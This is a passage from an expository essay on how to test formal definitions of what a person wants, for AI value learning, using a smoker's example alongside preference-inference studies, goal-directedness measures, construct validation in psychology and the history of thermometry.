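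Connie Rosati added, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that a judge with so much experience might be too different from the actual person to speak for her. If learning everything would make the smoker find her family and her worries trivial, it isn't clear why she should defer to the person she would become. Peter Railton had proposed that the informed self should say what she would want her actual, uninformed self to want. This deals with the difference in their tastes, but the advice still comes from the informed self's values, which the smoker may not share.

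A partial reply to both is that a test rarely needs a judge who knows everything. The smoker has to compare life with cigarettes and life without, and she may already have some experience of each. Changes such as a night's sleep and accurate figures about lung disease would make her a better judge of this question. She would accept them in advance, and they would leave her recognisably the same person. Small improvements could still mislead, since a judge closer to the ideal is not always better. In the retirement experiment, at least, repeated reconsideration kept moving the students' choices in the same direction within a session.

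Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises a problem that small steps don't remove. Idealising a person may lead to different values depending on what she learns, in what order, and whom she talks to. Asking an idealised version of her which way of idealising her is best doesn't settle the question, because that version must itself be chosen. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to decide which of her possible selves to trust, and that no procedure can do this for her.

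One can accept this and still use endorsement as a test wherever the reasonable ways of idealising her agree. Where they disagree, one can leave the question open, as Bernheim and Rangel's framework does with conflicting choices. Her answer to an open question would be partly a decision. When the smoker says that the evening cigarettes were mistakes, she may be reporting what she wanted all along, or she may be deciding it as she speaks. If she is deciding, a definition that returned "smoke more" the day before was not wrong, because she had not yet settled the matter, but it would be wrong to keep acting on it afterwards.

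## Performance on known and hard cases

A person's choices, survey answers and endorsements can each mislead, so a tester can also try a definition on cases where the right answer is known in advance or where almost everyone would give the same answer.

### Recovering a utility function that the tester chose

The tester can create cases where the utility function is known. In parameter recovery, the tester picks a utility function and a planner, simulates the resulting choices, and applies the definition to them. The tester then compares the utility function the definition produces with the original.

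Suppose the simulated smoker is noisily rational with β = ln 4, and smoking is worth 1 to her and refusing 0. She will smoke on about 80% of evenings. If the tester treats β as known, the estimated value of smoking will typically be off by about 0.6 after ten evenings and by about 0.06 after 1,000. The tester can use these errors to decide how much real data to collect.

A known case can also show that more data of the same kind won't help. The hyperbolic smoker gets a pleasure of 4 at once and a harm of 12 three days later, but her evening choices depend only on the difference, 4 − 12/4 = 1. A pleasure of 10 and a harm of 36 would give the same difference, so the tester can't recover the right pair from any number of evening choices, even if the tester assumes exactly the right planner. Choices made a day ahead add a second equation, 4/2 − 12/5 = −0.4, and only the original pair satisfies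 both.

Now suppose each smoker makes as many choices on the evening itself as a day ahead, and enough of both that chance doesn't affect the result. The tester infers the net value of a cigarette under each planner.

| Simulated smoker | True value | Inferred under noisy rationality | Inferred under hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | +1 | +1 | +6 |
| Hyperbolic | −8 | +0.24 | −8 |

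Both methods recover the smoker's values perfectly when the simulation uses the planner they assume. When it uses the other planner, the method that assumes noisy rationality gets the sign of the hyperbolic smoker's value wrong. The method that assumes hyperbolic discounting infers that the noisily rational smoker finds cigarettes slightly unpleasant at first and very beneficial three days later, because her liking for them doesn't weaken with a day's delay. Running only the matching simulations would therefore not show which method suits a real smoker. They show that each method works when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions may not hold for a real smoker, whose planner the tester didn't choose.

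The result also depends on how strictly the tester compares the inferred utility function with the true one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use several standards in their work on people who are still learning what they like. The loosest requires only that the two functions have the same best option, and the strictest requires every reward to match. An observer who names a film-goer's latest choice as her favourite meets the loosest standard but not the strictest. A claim that the method recovered her preferences can therefore mean only that it found her favourite kind of film.

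Some experiments keep the known goal but replace the simulated planner with a real person or language model. Hong and colleagues knew that their players were trying to reach the landing pad even when they crashed beside it, and Abels and colleagues told their language models what to care about. These tests are more demanding because the tester did not program the mistakes. But an assigned goal covers only a narrow task and may leave out other things a player wants, such as enjoying the game.

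### Human judges as the standard

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) used other people's judgement as the standard, on the assumption that people are good at working out what someone wants in simple, familiar situations. The situation in the paper was a walk to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store.

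Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the cafe. Both discount hyperbolically, but Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee that the donuts will tempt her, while Beth is "sophisticated" and does. The researchers' program compares many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and random error, using Bayes' rule to find which best explain a walk. It infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not so much more that she could resist them.

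In one experiment, 120 people saw the walker choose the cafe twice, then rated possible explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's walk. In another experiment, people who had not seen those earlier choices wrote their own explanations. The program and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

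The third experiment tested the inference of preferences directly. Fifty people saw someone eat at the donut chain twice and take a longer route to eat at the cafe once. Of the fifty, 54% said that the person preferred the cafe, and the program's estimated probability of this was 59%. A program that doesn't model temptation infers that the person prefers donuts.

This is decent evidence that people don't simply count choices, since most of them would then have said donuts. It is much weaker evidence that they favour the cafe, because the 54% has a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin. The closeness of 54% and 59% means little, because the 54% is a share of judges and the 59% is a degree of confidence. The 59% also rises if the designer assumes in advance that very erratic choice is less likely.

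The judges had no access to the walker's true preferences either. They probably recognised temptation because they know about donuts, so they added a normative assumption that the walks alone do not contain. Agreement with the judges shows that a definition matches ordinary assumptions about lunch, but not that those assumptions are right, and it is no help in areas where people have no experience. Evans and colleagues listed alternatives to human judgement as a priority for further work.

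### Rocks and thermostats

A rock should get no utility function. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this intuition into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues a goal, with some errors. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

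where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over the possible rules.

The informal examples give the results one would hope for. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short and useful description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

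The idea was tested on an object moving among four balloons in a grid. The possible goals are the balloons, and the possible rules depend on the object's last move and what is in front of it. If the object takes ten steps in a straight line across empty cells, the formulas give these steps a probability of 1/286 under the device description. If one balloon lies straight ahead and the others behind, the probability under the agent description is about 1/44, so the odds favour an agent by 6.5 to 1. If all four lie directly behind, the probability under the agent description is less than one in 600,000, and the odds favour a device by more than 2,000 to 1.

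But a stone sliding across ice towards a balloon would follow the same ten-step path as someone walking to it, and the formula would classify the stone as a probable agent. *Discovering Agents* can catch this error because it defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone moved the balloon, the walker would change course but the stone wouldn't. An ordinary thermostat, considered apart from the engineers who designed it, isn't an agent by this definition either. If someone rewired it so that "heat" cooled the room, it would still switch on "heat" when the room was cold. However, the AlphaGo network with its weights frozen would also fail this test, because it would keep playing the old moves if the rules changed, even though many people would say that it plays to win.

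Kosoy's measure correctly gives the rock a low score, because a policy's score can't exceed its complexity and "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The formula still picks the highest-scoring utility function, however low its score, so the designer has to set a minimum score below which the definition returns nothing.

### Strong optimisers

At the other extreme, a system that pursues a goal very well should score high. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves something like this for its own measure, which gives 0 to a system that acts at random and the maximum to one that always takes the uniquely best action. For example, a mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its success at avoiding the cheese is equally unlikely to be an accident.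 The score falls as the goal gets easier, even for a perfect policy, because many other policies would then do well.

The corresponding result may fail for Kosoy's measure, as a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argued. Take a utility function U and a program that searches through possible plans for the one with the highest expected U. The search procedure takes some fixed number of bits, C. The program also needs U, which takes K(U) bits, and a number that says how thoroughly to search. A gigantic number can have a short description, because a fast-growing function can produce it from a small number k, which takes only about log₂ k bits to write. The complexity of the program is therefore at most about

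C + K(U) + log₂ k.

The measure subtracts K(U), so under U the program scores at most C + log₂ k. It might score higher under another utility function V. If V is at most C bits simpler than U, the program's score under V is at most 2C + log₂ k. If V is more than C bits simpler, a similar program that searches for the best V should do at least as well by V. This second program is only C + K(V) + log₂ k bits long, so the first program's score under V is again at most C + log₂ k. The reader allowed that the second program might not do as well for some odd utility functions.

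With a search procedure of 1,000 bits and k equal to a million, the score can't exceed about 2,020 bits, even if the program outperforms everyone alive. The same reasoning limits the scores of ordinary people. A search program for any utility function we attribute to the smoker would do better than she does, so she can score at most about 1,020 bits, even if describing her brain would take trillions of bits.

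Kosoy already knew of the problem and plans to replace this toy model with a measure that also counts computing time. Suppose, for example, that the new measure added one bit for every doubling of the running time. A search that took 2 to the power of a trillion steps would then have an extra trillion bits, so it would no longer compete with the smoker on bit count.

### A committee, a homeopathic pill and a blue cube

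In an online exchange about extracting utility functions from behaviour, Christiano asked Kosoy what the method would return for a committee. The right answer seems to be whatever its members would agree on after bargaining. Kosoy replied that if the members choose an option where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, they maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. A definition that looks for a single utility function will therefore return approximately that sum.

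Suppose Ann and Bob can choose among three budgets, or draw lots between them, and each gets 0 if they don't agree. One budget is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Bob, another is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. They choose the compromise, which maximises the weighted sum of their utilities if the weights sum to 1 and Ann's is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The definition might take the middle of this range and weight Ann and Bob equally.

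An AI system then finds a new plan, worth 16 to Ann and 3 to Bob. With equal weights, the new plan totals 19 and the old compromise totals 14, so the system adopts the new plan. In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of compromise, the parties maximise the product of their gains. Here they would do that by drawing lots at nearly even odds between the new plan and the old compromise. The lottery is worth about 11.4 to Ann and 5.1 to Bob on average. Kosoy pointed out this kind of mismatch, but wasn't sure how serious it was.

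Christiano objected that real committees are less efficient. If Ann and Bob settle on a muddled budget worth 5 to each, no weighting makes it better than the compromise. To infer what they wanted, the definition needs a theory of how they went wrong. Christiano saw no way to do this except to predict how the committee would deliberate, and then the prediction could itself serve as the definition. Kosoy saw no difference in principle between a committee and an imperfectly rational person. The smoker is a fair example, since her morning resolutions and evening choices look like the votes of two committee members who never meet.

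Kosoy's theory of error treats people as having limited computing power and odd starting beliefs. In Kosoy's example, a sick person begins 90% confident that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, then sees the result of a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. Without time to think, the person doesn't connect the trial with the choice of pill and takes the homeopathic one, but with time to think, they can see the connection and take the conventional one.

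If nine illnesses in ten leave no time to think, noisy rationality implies that the person likes homeopathic pills. Kosoy's approach implies that the person wants to get better, since only that explains why they switch after reflection. This seems right, because a false belief about the pills shouldn't count as a wish for them. Someone who loved the ritual of homeopathy would instead take the same pill after any amount of thought.

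A definition that is free to attribute both wishes and beliefs to a person can explain too much. If a man refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, the definition could attribute his refusal to a value or to a mistaken belief about the afterlife. Kosoy acknowledged the danger of overfitting and hoped that the right formalism would avoid it.

A participant in the exchange then asked about values that depend on unsolved philosophical problems. Kosoy answered with an example about imaginary aliens, the Zerg, who hold "rubes" sacred and "bleggs" abhorrent. All Zerg agree that red cubes are rubes and that blue egg-shaped objects are bleggs, but they disagree about blue cubes. If they would in fact conclude, given enough time, that blue cubes are rubes, a good definition should give blue cubes a positive value now.

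This approach treats an undecided concept like the undecided question of which pill works, and it is attractive when the deliberation has one outcome. But if the answer depends on which argument the Zerg hear first, as Carlsmith warns it may for people, there is no single fact about what they would conclude, and a definition that returned a precise number would fail the case.

### Outcomes nobody has faced

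Many of a person's values never show up in her choices because the occasion never arises. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never had to run from one there, yet we can be confident that he wouldn't like it, and equally confident that a stranger wouldn't.

Statistics can sometimes fill such gaps. A music service can predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard, because many people with similar tastes have heard it. But there is no such record for a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe, and the more powerful an AI system is, the more outcomes of this kind it can bring about. De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer values from other values instead. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus its effect on other things the person cares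 about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x. If flu is worth −100 to a woman, and she believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccination is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If a sting is worth −200 and she puts the chance of one at 5% with a scorpion in the room, the scorpion is worth −10, though she has never met one.

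A method that uses only the fact that a person gets vaccinated against flu may infer that she likes being vaccinated. It would then keep recommending the injection after flu had disappeared. De Font-Reaulx blames utility functions for this error because they represent how much she values something but not why. The criticism is fair for functions that score each event separately, but a utility function over complete outcomes would avoid the error, since it could score getting flu and derive the value of vaccination from her beliefs about its effects.

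Observed choices can help us judge how much a new outcome matters to a person if it affects things she already values, as long as we also know what she believes. But they can't settle cases that depend on exactly what she valued all along. Sotala's *Desiderata for a model of human values* describes a real case of this kind. American law traditionally held that landowners controlled everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, someone had to decide whether landowners could forbid flights overhead, and the law changed to limit their control to a certain height.

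Before aeroplanes existed, a farmer who chased trespassers off his fields behaved the same whether he wanted nobody above his land at any height or nobody close enough to disturb him. Knowing why he cared about trespassers would help distinguish the two. If he wanted privacy and undamaged crops, a plane far overhead barely affects either. If he cared about ownership itself, nothing he had done would show how high he thought it extended, and he may never have had a view.

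### Requirements that conflict

Designers often begin with a list of properties that a good definition must have, and such lists can be impossible to satisfy. A group of researchers ran into this when they looked for a measure of optimisation, that is, of how much an action improves on what would have happened anyway. They wanted the measure to meet these conditions:

- It changes continuously with its inputs.
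- Multiplying the utility function by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to the utility function makes no difference.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- It is higher whenever the action achieves higher expected utility.
- For a lottery between two results, it is the average of the measures for each.

They also wanted the measure to be "interesting", meaning that it gives information that expected utility doesn't. They proved that any measure meeting the six formal conditions is just expected utility on a suitable scale. The last condition makes the measure an average of scores for individual outcomes. The condition before it makes those averages rank lotteries the same way expected utility does, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only the zero and unit of the scale can be chosen freely. Since "interesting" has no exact definition,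 the result is strong evidence, but not a strict proof, that the formal conditions conflict with being interesting.

Avoiding this problem requires dropping a condition. Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the one on lotteries, under which a coin toss between two options is worth the average of their values. He would instead measure optimisation by the smallest change in the probabilities that would give a result at least as good as the one achieved. If a good result already had a 50% chance, making it certain counts as 1 bit of optimisation, and raising its chance to 75% counts as about 0.19 bits. A coin toss between making it certain and doing nothing also gives a 75% chance, but the dropped condition would have made that worth half a bit. Another reader questioned the condition that a better result always counts as more optimisation. For example, someone who wants money might be able to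 take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it must count as more optimisation, although the robbery seems harder to carry out.

Sotala proposes informal requirements for a model of human values. It should be useful for building safe AI, psychologically realistic, testable, able to explain how values drive behaviour, and compatible with existing theories. It should also allow for inner conflict, for values that change, and for extending old values to new cases. Sotala applied these requirements to a 2015 proposal by Sezener, which treats a person's values as the reward function most likely to have produced their actions, assuming that simpler functions are more likely to begin with. Sotala judged that the proposal would be useful if correct, but that it was too general to test and did not allow for inner conflict or changing values.

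These requirements can also conflict. A model that faithfully describes the smoker's conflict contains both of her wishes, but an AI system with a fixed goal needs a single ranking. A model that follows her changing values returns a different function after she quits, which may give the system a reason to influence how her values change. Because the list is informal, no proof can show whether these conflicts are avoidable. But Sotala regards usefulness for AI safety as the most important requirement, and the others as arguably special cases of it, which suggests that it should take priority.

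### When to give up the definition and when the intuition

When a definition's verdict on a case clashes with intuition, either may be wrong. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for adjusting both until they agree. A clash is stronger evidence against the definition when the intuition is more reliable. Suppose a wrong definition clashes with intuition in half of all hard cases. If people's intuition about a case is right 95% of the time, a right definition clashes with it only 5% of the time, so a clash multiplies the odds that the definition is wrong by 10. If the intuition is right 60% of the time, a clash multiplies those odds by only 1.25. Intuition is probably fairly reliable about the homeopathic pill and unreliable about the thermostat, so a designer can reasonably accept a good theory's verdict on what thermostats want.

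The source of the error also matters. A strange result for a rock does little harm if it comes from something peculiar to rocks. The low scores of short search programs are a more serious problem, because the same reasoning limits every human's score. Kosoy was right to plan a different measure rather than accept this result.

A designer can also keep the formula and claim less for it, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does with two awkward results. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first step leads them into different situations. Any policy without randomness also gets the top score if the tester measures its goal-directedness towards its own actions. The paper therefore describes the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal. This approach works for a measuring instrument but is riskier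 for a utility definition, because an AI system that maximises the function may create the unfamiliar situations that its designer had excluded.

If a designer adds a clause to handle the homeopathic pill, passing that case afterwards is no evidence that the definition is right, so it makes sense to set some hard cases aside before the repairs begin and use them to test the repaired definition. Kosoy once suggested using a very capable mathematical AI system to work out how a proposed utility function ranks simple scenarios that people can specify exactly. A definition that passes these tests could still fail disastrously in complicated scenarios, but Kosoy argued that passing them is much better evidence for a definition that people have principled reasons to believe than for a system built from rules of thumb.

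## Whether any test avoids assuming the answer

Holding out some hard cases stops a designer from tuning a definition to fit them, but someone still has to decide the right answer to each one. The other tests need a similar decision. Suppose a definition returns "smoke more" for the smoker and correctly predicts that she will accept eight of the next ten cigarettes. A tester can count this as a success only by assuming something like "people mostly choose what they want". That assumption is nearly the same as noisy rationality, which may be the definition being tested.

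The same problem arises for any evidence. A utility definition states how facts about a person determine what she wants, so anyone who reads a fact as support for the definition already has a view on how they do. If that view comes from the definition itself, the test is circular. If it comes from a rival definition, the rival needs testing first. If it comes from intuition, it is a normative assumption, and people who don't share the intuition have no reason to accept the result. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) mention this regress in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, where they write of the "infinite frustration" of relating every standard to a more ultimate one.

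### What each test assumes

| Test | Premise that turns a pass into evidence about what she wants | How the premise can fail for the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of choices | Her wants produce her choices in the way the assumed planner describes | She gives in to temptation, and the planner counts this as wanting |
| Agreement between methods | The methods aim at the same want and don't share a mistake | Two methods both count cigarettes |
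| Stability under modelling choices | The alternatives the tester tried include all the reasonable ones | The tester left out a planner that would have reversed the result |
| Fit with stated preferences | She knows what she wants and reports it truthfully | She says "quit" because people expect smokers to say so |
| Endorsement | Her judgement of her choices has more authority than the choices themselves | She judges differently in the morning and in the evening |
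| Known and hard cases | Onlookers, or the tester, know the right answer, and it carries over to her | Onlookers see temptation where she sees a pleasure worth its price |

Some of these premises assume far more than others. The claim that people always want what they choose is much stronger than the claim that a woman judges her smoking better when she is rested and informed than when she is tired and misinformed. A circular argument is useless to someone who doubts its premise, but two people who disagree about a definition may still share a mild premise and can then use it to test the definition.

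### Shared judgements about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann treat their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nothing about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. They also locate the gap in the probability calculation. How well a reward function R explains a policy π depends on the planners p that might connect them:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The factor P(π | R, p) is easy to find, because a planner either turns R into π or doesn't. The factor P(p) is the probability of each planner before anyone has looked at the person. Her policy can't supply this number, so the analyst has to.

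Yet people judge one another's wants every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn by observation. Armstrong later suggested an explanation, which is that evolution gave people similar mental equipment for estimating what someone wants. If E stands for a person's way of making such estimates, then roughly

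E_friend(behaviour) ≈ E_doctor(behaviour) ≈ E_smoker(inner history).

The smoker's friend and doctor watch her and conclude that she wants to quit but gives in. She reaches much the same conclusion from her own thoughts. All three can also predict her behaviour fairly well, because people's ways of predicting behaviour evolved to work with such estimates of what a person wants. On this account, the agreement shows that the three judges are alike, not that they have each detected the same independent fact.

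Armstrong gives the practical example of a programmer who builds a detector for clickbait, meaning headlines that get people to click on articles they don't really want to read. The programmer collects examples, trains a model and adjusts it until the classifications look right. Each adjustment builds the programmer's view of what readers really want into the system, even though it feels like ordinary debugging. Armstrong doesn't object to this when programmers and readers judge alike, but he advises checking whether they do.

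People sometimes explain the same behaviour differently. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character and Indians gave more weight to circumstances. If a woman smokes, an onlooker who looks to character may say that she likes smoking, and one who looks to circumstances may say that her friend keeps offering her cigarettes. Each explanation would lead to a different kind of help. Armstrong expects the problem to be worse in unfamiliar situations, such as when people can edit their own minds. Suppose a pill would remove the smoker's craving for good and she declines it. She might value the craving, distrust the pill or be giving in again. People get little practice in ordinary life at telling these reasons apart.

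One objection to Armstrong compares values with the files on a computer. Someone who simulated every particle in the machine would never need the idea of a file, so an argument like his would seem to prove that computers have no files. Yet a rough definition, such as "files are what the file viewer shows", works well enough. The comparison supports using rough premises. But engineers designed the file system and the viewer together, so people can use the viewer as the standard for settling disputes about files. There is no such standard for what the smoker wants, and the dispute is partly about whether to use her evening choices or her morning judgement as the standard.

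### Networks of laws

Cronbach and Meehl proposed a way to test measures of qualities such as anxiety, for which no single observation is a satisfactory standard. They would judge a measure by its place in a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the quality to other qualities and to things people can observe.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If further studies find that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. A network of such findings can support a measure even though none of them is the final standard, but Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers can at best adopt an interpretation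 of a test and never show it to be correct.

A network for "the smoker wants to quit" would include more than her evenings. If she wants to quit, we would expect her to buy nicotine patches, avoid the bar in weeks when her resolve is weak, feel relief when her friend stays away, and try harder after bad news about her lungs. Each of these supports a definition that returns "quit", and anyone defending a definition that returns "smoke more" has to explain them all some other way. The test is still circular, since each law assumes something about wanting, but a wrong definition is less likely to fit a large network than a single observation.

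The method also needs people to accept roughly the same network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the other that it doesn't. Two designers who mean different things by "what she wants" would likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about a utility function. Even where people agree, the work is laborious. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers have done it as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid.

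In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) defend the logic of construct validation, which requires a measure to cohere with a plausible theory, with people's answers and with other knowledge. They object that psychologists who apply it to well-being rely on correlations and avoid the theory, which hides value judgements in what looks like statistics. For example, part of the case for one popular scale of life satisfaction was a correlation of 0.43 between the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois and interview ratings of how active and keen on self-directed learning they were. This supports the scale only if a satisfied old person should be active and keen on learning, which someone who thinks a quiet retirement can be just as satisfying would reject.

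Correlations also don't show which of two plausible measures is right. People's evaluations of their lives correlate more with income and material prosperity, while measures of their feelings correlate more with being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers prefer the evaluations because they respond more to the circumstances policymakers care about. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that if well-being consists of pleasant experience, it may not depend much on those circumstances. A designer would face the same choice between a definition that tracks what the smoker spends and one that tracks what she regrets.

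They propose a further requirement, "normative validity", that a measure respect what is important about the thing it measures. One widely used mood questionnaire would have trouble meeting it, because it asks whether people feel "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. Its designers had used a statistical procedure to shorten the list. Normative validity still depends on a normative assumption, but it is an improvement because the designer has to state that assumption where critics can challenge it.

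Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, add that this kind of validation answers a sceptic only if theories of well-being are open to revision by data. Many moral philosophers think they aren't. The objection matters much more for definitions of what is good for a person than for definitions meant only to explain her choices, since nobody doubts that data can overturn the latter.

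### How the thermometer escaped

Physics once had the same kind of circularity problem and largely overcame it. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of New York University lecture slides, explains the history step by step, drawing on a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang. Early instrument makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, then divided the space between evenly. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer in the same bath read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. To find out which was right, they needed to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but they couldn't measure that without a thermometer they already trusted.

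In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the resulting temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that a given amount of water needs the same heat for each degree, whatever its temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption, and nobody could check it without a reliable thermometer. A tester who picks a planner by assuming that the smoker's choices reveal her wants has the same problem, because nobody can check that assumption without a reliable way to measure her wants.

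Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by assuming much less. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings varied with the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal glass read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault could reject mercury without a theory of heat because the test rests on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation.

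Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that he had shown only that air thermometers behaved more consistently than their rivals, not that they were correct. The test might also have been inconclusive, since several types could have passed while disagreeing with one another, or none could have passed.

Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an earlier one and may then correct it. People accepted early temperature instruments because these roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted the instruments over that sense. According to NYU's slides, Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on a pair of glasses while looking through them. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier used the same history to show how people can come to trust a measure over the standard that first justified it. They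 also gave the example of intelligence tests, which psychologists first accepted because the scores agreed with teachers' judgements. Later, psychologists trusted a high score even when three teachers called the child stupid.

### Whether wants obey laws

A utility definition could follow this path if wants had regularities that instruments could track. People's agreement about many easy cases is a starting point, much like their agreement that boiling water is hotter than ice. Regnault's kind of consistency, where instruments of one type agree with each other, is harder to find. The tasks that measure risk preference are supposed to be instruments of one type, but they give quite different values for the same student. Asking people about their attitude to risk gives steadier results, so a designer might at least drop the tasks, as Regnault dropped mercury thermometers.

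The principle of single value is doubtful for preferences. If two thermometers give different temperatures for the same bath, a physicist concludes that at least one of them is wrong. Measures that give different preferences for the same person may also be wrong, but if Thoma is right about imprecise preferences, there may be no single value to measure.

The best candidate for a law is that people act on their wants in light of their beliefs. If the hyperbolic smoker learns that the harm is 24 rather than 12, it weighs 24/4 = 6 in the evening, more than the pleasure of 4, so she should refuse. A definition that gives smoking a value of 1 predicts no change, so her refusal would refute it. But the reversed account, in which she picks what looks worse, also predicts that she will refuse, because smoking now looks worth −4 + 6 = 2 to her.

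Anders Celsius originally numbered his temperature scale in reverse, with 0 at the boiling point of water and 100 at the freezing point. This did no harm, because the direction of a temperature scale is a convention and everyone knew which end was hot. But an AI system would supply or withhold cigarettes depending on the direction of a utility scale, and no law linking wants, beliefs and actions determines that direction.

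Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) require more of a law in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. In the smoker's case, some state in her would have to cause both the patches and the cigarettes. Neuroscience might find such a state, which would be a much better foundation than a pattern of correlations. But a scientist would still have to decide whether to call it a want, an urge or a habit. The same question remained open for Armstrong's button-pressing agent, even with its complete algorithm known.

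Iteration doesn't always lead to the same answer either. NYU's slides compare it with Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by repeatedly improving a guess, but can fail if the first guess is too far off. When a choice doesn't fit, a designer who starts from noisy rationality can explain it by adding a want, such as relief from craving, while one who starts from a theory of biases can explain it by adding a bias. Both accounts fit the choices better after each step, but nothing in the process makes them converge.

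The vague idea may also have more than one legitimate precise version. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong points out that two modern ideas descend from "it feels hot today". One is the physicist's temperature, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy (roughly, its disorder). The other is the scientific account of how warmth feels. "What she wants" could similarly divide into what explains her choices and what she would endorse, each with its own good measure.

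Isaac (2018), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, is more hopeful about loops in general. He argues that instruments and theories can correct each other in a circle and still yield some true knowledge, namely fixed points that don't depend on the investigators' interests. For the smoker, a fixed point might be that she doesn't want lung disease, since every sensible procedure would give that result. Her ranking of an evening cigarette against her resolution is probably not a fixed point.

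There is also a limit to how far a measure of wants can overrule the judgements it starts from. People accept a thermometer reading that contradicts how warm something feels to the hand. But if a utility definition is meant to capture what the smoker would endorse, her objection to its result after reflection is evidence against the definition. A designer may override a hurried judgement of hers, but not every judgement she could make.

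### Fit and usefulness instead of truth

A designer can also stop trying to match a hidden target and judge a definition by how well it fits with other judgements and how useful it is. One way to do this is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in moral philosophy in 1971. It is openly circular, since every judgement, including the starting ones, can be revised in light of the others. Armstrong and Mindermann mention it among the proposals for finding people's true reward functions, all of which they dismiss as underdefined and disputed. The smoker's doctor and her friend could each reach a coherent view of what she wants and still disagree.

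In 1950 Rudolf Carnap described a related procedure, explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He wanted the replacement also to be similar to the original, fruitful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. Temperature, for example, replaced loose talk of warm and cold with a quantity that appears in many laws. Carnap held that an explication should be judged by whether it is satisfactory, not whether it is true. Armstrong takes a similar attitude in *Learning values, or defining them?*, where he asks whether a procedure is a good definition of values.

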